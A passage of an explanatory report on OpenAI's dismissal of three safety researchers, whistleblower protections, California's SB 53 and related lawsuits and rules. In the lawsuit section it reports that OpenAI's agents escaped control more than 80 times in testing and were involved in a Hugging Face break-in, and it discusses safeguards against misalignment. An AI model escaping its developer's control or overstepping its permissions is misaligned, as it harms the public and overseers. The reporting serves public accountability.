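OpenAI's public explanation was broader. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reports a company statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

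The three fired researchers deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential material with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the site's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the three say they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives.

OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and working with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but did not publish the details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

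### Questions from Congress

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

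The letter contained 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter, sent on August 31, had not mentioned the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring. A letter from members of the minority party has no legal force. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by late November, though it may have answered privately.

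### Why outsiders can't establish retaliation

The three researchers' claim that OpenAI retaliated against them rests mainly on circumstantial evidence. They had pressed executives on safety shortly before OpenAI fired them. Korbak says nobody put the reasons in writing, and all three say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had supposedly mishandled.

But OpenAI had a reason to investigate that was unrelated to silencing criticism. Someone had apparently told reporters about the design of its most valuable model, and the security team then found self-deleting messages to a person it suspected. A company could fire people in that situation even if it welcomed their views on safety. OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation".

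Comparisons with other employees would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's stated reason would look weak if 40 colleagues had used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs. If the company had fired everyone it caught doing so, including people who had never mentioned safety, retaliation would look unlikely. Investigators would also need the exact rules in force at the time and any messages in which executives discussed the three. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence and may have legitimate reasons to keep some of it private.

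The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team and had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, is similarly hard for outsiders to judge. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These two disputed dismissals don't establish a pattern.

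### Silence without retaliation

A confidentiality rule can stop staff from reporting safety concerns even if the company never punishes anyone for raising them. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an outside evaluator that a test was badly designed, but she isn't sure which details count as secret. If she thinks she has a 2% chance of losing her job and shares, together worth $3 million, by speaking, her expected loss is $60,000. She would lose the same amount whether OpenAI fired her for criticising the test or for misjudging what counts as a trade secret, and she gains nothing personally from speaking.

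Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, but one would expect such fear after dismissals with no public explanation. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

The rules OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, one of its four outside evaluators, in November are clearer but restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't give Apollo a detailed tip in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the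 AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all, and none could read the company's internal messages.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to thezvi. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

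OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets. On October 13, federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The arrest came after OpenAI fired the researchers, so it doesn't explain their dismissal, but it makes the company's fear of spying easier to understand.

The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that employees had told OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders could easily obtain its technology. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI said it invests heavily in security. A company that had limited access to its secrets earlier might now have less need to limit what its employees say.

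### What California's SB 53 adds

California's SB 53 turns some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. In *California continues to lead on AI with new legislation and enforcement steps*, the law firm Jenner & Block calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

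These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind the law lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The tester's finding would probably qualify, but Tumbler Ridge would not, because about 32 people died or were injured.

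The company must then comply with its published framework. For a tester, this is the law's most important requirement, because an executive who ignores a written threshold may now be breaking the law as well as company policy. But the company still writes the threshold and can weaken it before a launch, as long as it publishes its reasons.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff. The company must give anyone who files a report a monthly update on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any whom the report accuses. These requirements are firmer than OpenAI's statement that some issues may reach the Audit Committee, but monthly updates are little use to a tester who has only a week left.

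The protection from retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports.

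SB 53 would protect the tester if she told her manager. A sales employee who saw her results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 does not list METR or newspapers as recipients of protected reports.

If Korbak or Balesni sued, a court would therefore probably focus more on the concerns they raised inside OpenAI than on what they told Greenblatt. They would have to show that those concerns met the law's definition of danger and contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because the company has to produce its evidence. However, an argument about which designs AI companies should avoid may not count as a report of a specific danger.

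Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the framework rules, up to $1 million per violation, but staff who suffer retaliation can sue for themselves. In the earlier launch example, delaying left the company $15 million worse off than going ahead when its policy carried no sanction. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove 16 violations at the maximum penalty to make delay the better financial choice. With a 25% chance of detection, it would have to prove more than 60. The law probably influences companies more through embarrassment, legal costs and the authority it gives their own lawyers than through these penalties.

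### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It said OpenAI had launched the model without these safeguards.

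OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

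The two sides disagreed about what the framework required of a model with strong hacking skills and limited independence, and about whether OpenAI could tell that this model's independence was limited. OpenAI relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

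OpenAI's reading is plausibly what it intended, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own. But OpenAI explained this reading in the report it published alongside the model, after it had decided to launch. It could have amended the framework and published its reasons beforehand, and would have faced little more than some criticism.

The dispute reveals a weakness in making companies obey rules they write themselves. The threat of penalties already encourages companies to make vague promises, and if a vague rule might later block a launch, the company can choose the reading that allows it. A regulator could make vague wording less useful to companies by asking them to define unclear terms in advance, or by interpreting ambiguous rules as requiring the safer course.

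California has not announced any penalty over the complaint. That doesn't prove OpenAI complied, because prosecutors may decline a case for many reasons, such as a maximum fine too small to justify the work.

### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but under older laws. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the first claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

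Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey state law. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the department alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts this argument, companies' safety promises could become enforceable through ordinary consumer law even where SB 53 doesn't apply.

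SB 53 may not apply well to the break-in. Its duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and the break-in caused neither. The state could still cite breaches of SB 53 as unlawful practices under the Unfair Competition Law.

The lawsuit has already produced new information. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the 80 may have been minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

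OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer had identified. In remarks quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand what its models had done, and would keep sharing information with the state. No court has ruled on the allegations.

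The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be only $400,000, although a court might count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The other remedies would be a greater threat to OpenAI. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order could restrict how it tests models. Boeing's agreement with prosecutors suggests that a company may not carry out such an order well.

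Attorney General Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI's policy and SB 53 both name the attorney general as someone staff may approach, so an employee who responds has much better protection than one who calls a reporter.

Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups cite attacks by AI agents and ask for court orders. Private plaintiffs must usually show that they lost money or property because of an unfair practice, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

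### Rules in New York, Illinois and Europe

Other governments offer different combinations of protection and inspection.

| Rule | Protection for staff | Check on compliance | Highest penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches | The attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force from January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | None of its own | A new state office assesses developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from January 1, 2027 |
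| EU AI Act | Workers who report breaches, under EU whistleblower rules | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

New York's general labour law already protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois extended its whistleblower law to similar dangers on January 1, 2025. Neither law requires the danger to be catastrophic, so a tester who warned of a smaller harm would have a stronger claim in those states than under SB 53.

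The EU's fines are large enough to affect a decision to launch. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a fine of 3% of that would be nearly $1 billion, almost a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's whistleblower rules also protect former workers and contractors. They protect people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. The rules are most useful to staff in Europe, and an engineer in San Francisco might not be able to rely on them.

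The EU also has a stronger system for outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed its code of practice for advanced models, which generally expects independent evaluators to examine the most capable ones. Short and Toffel's study of American factories suggests that this kind of outside scrutiny matters. But the EU has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

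### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called these commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them. They may still have had some effect, since OpenAI linked its November agreements with evaluators to the accord.

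OpenAI fired the three researchers two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, contrasts the company's promise to give evaluators information with its firing of people for allegedly doing so. The contrast is a little unfair if the researchers did reveal secrets that no evaluator needed. But under the accord, OpenAI decides what an evaluator needs, and neither evaluators nor employees can appeal to anyone who can overrule it.

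A law requiring audits could specify what auditors may see, whom they may interview and what they may publish. Without those details, a company could comply by hiring a friendly auditor and controlling its access.

### Attempts to override state laws

The federal government could still weaken the state laws. In 2025, Congress rejected a proposal to ban states from regulating AI. That autumn, lawmakers considered adding a similar provision to a defence bill. Attorneys general from 36 states opposed it, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

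No federal law appears to have overridden SB 53 by late November 2026. If Congress passed one, the duty to publish and follow a framework would be an obvious target. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might survive, because it relies on laws that apply to every kind of business.

Congress could also extend protection to staff in every state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators, to Congress or inside their company. It does not appear to have passed. It also would not clearly protect an employee who took her concerns to outside evaluators at METR or Apollo, who are more likely than most officials to understand those concerns.
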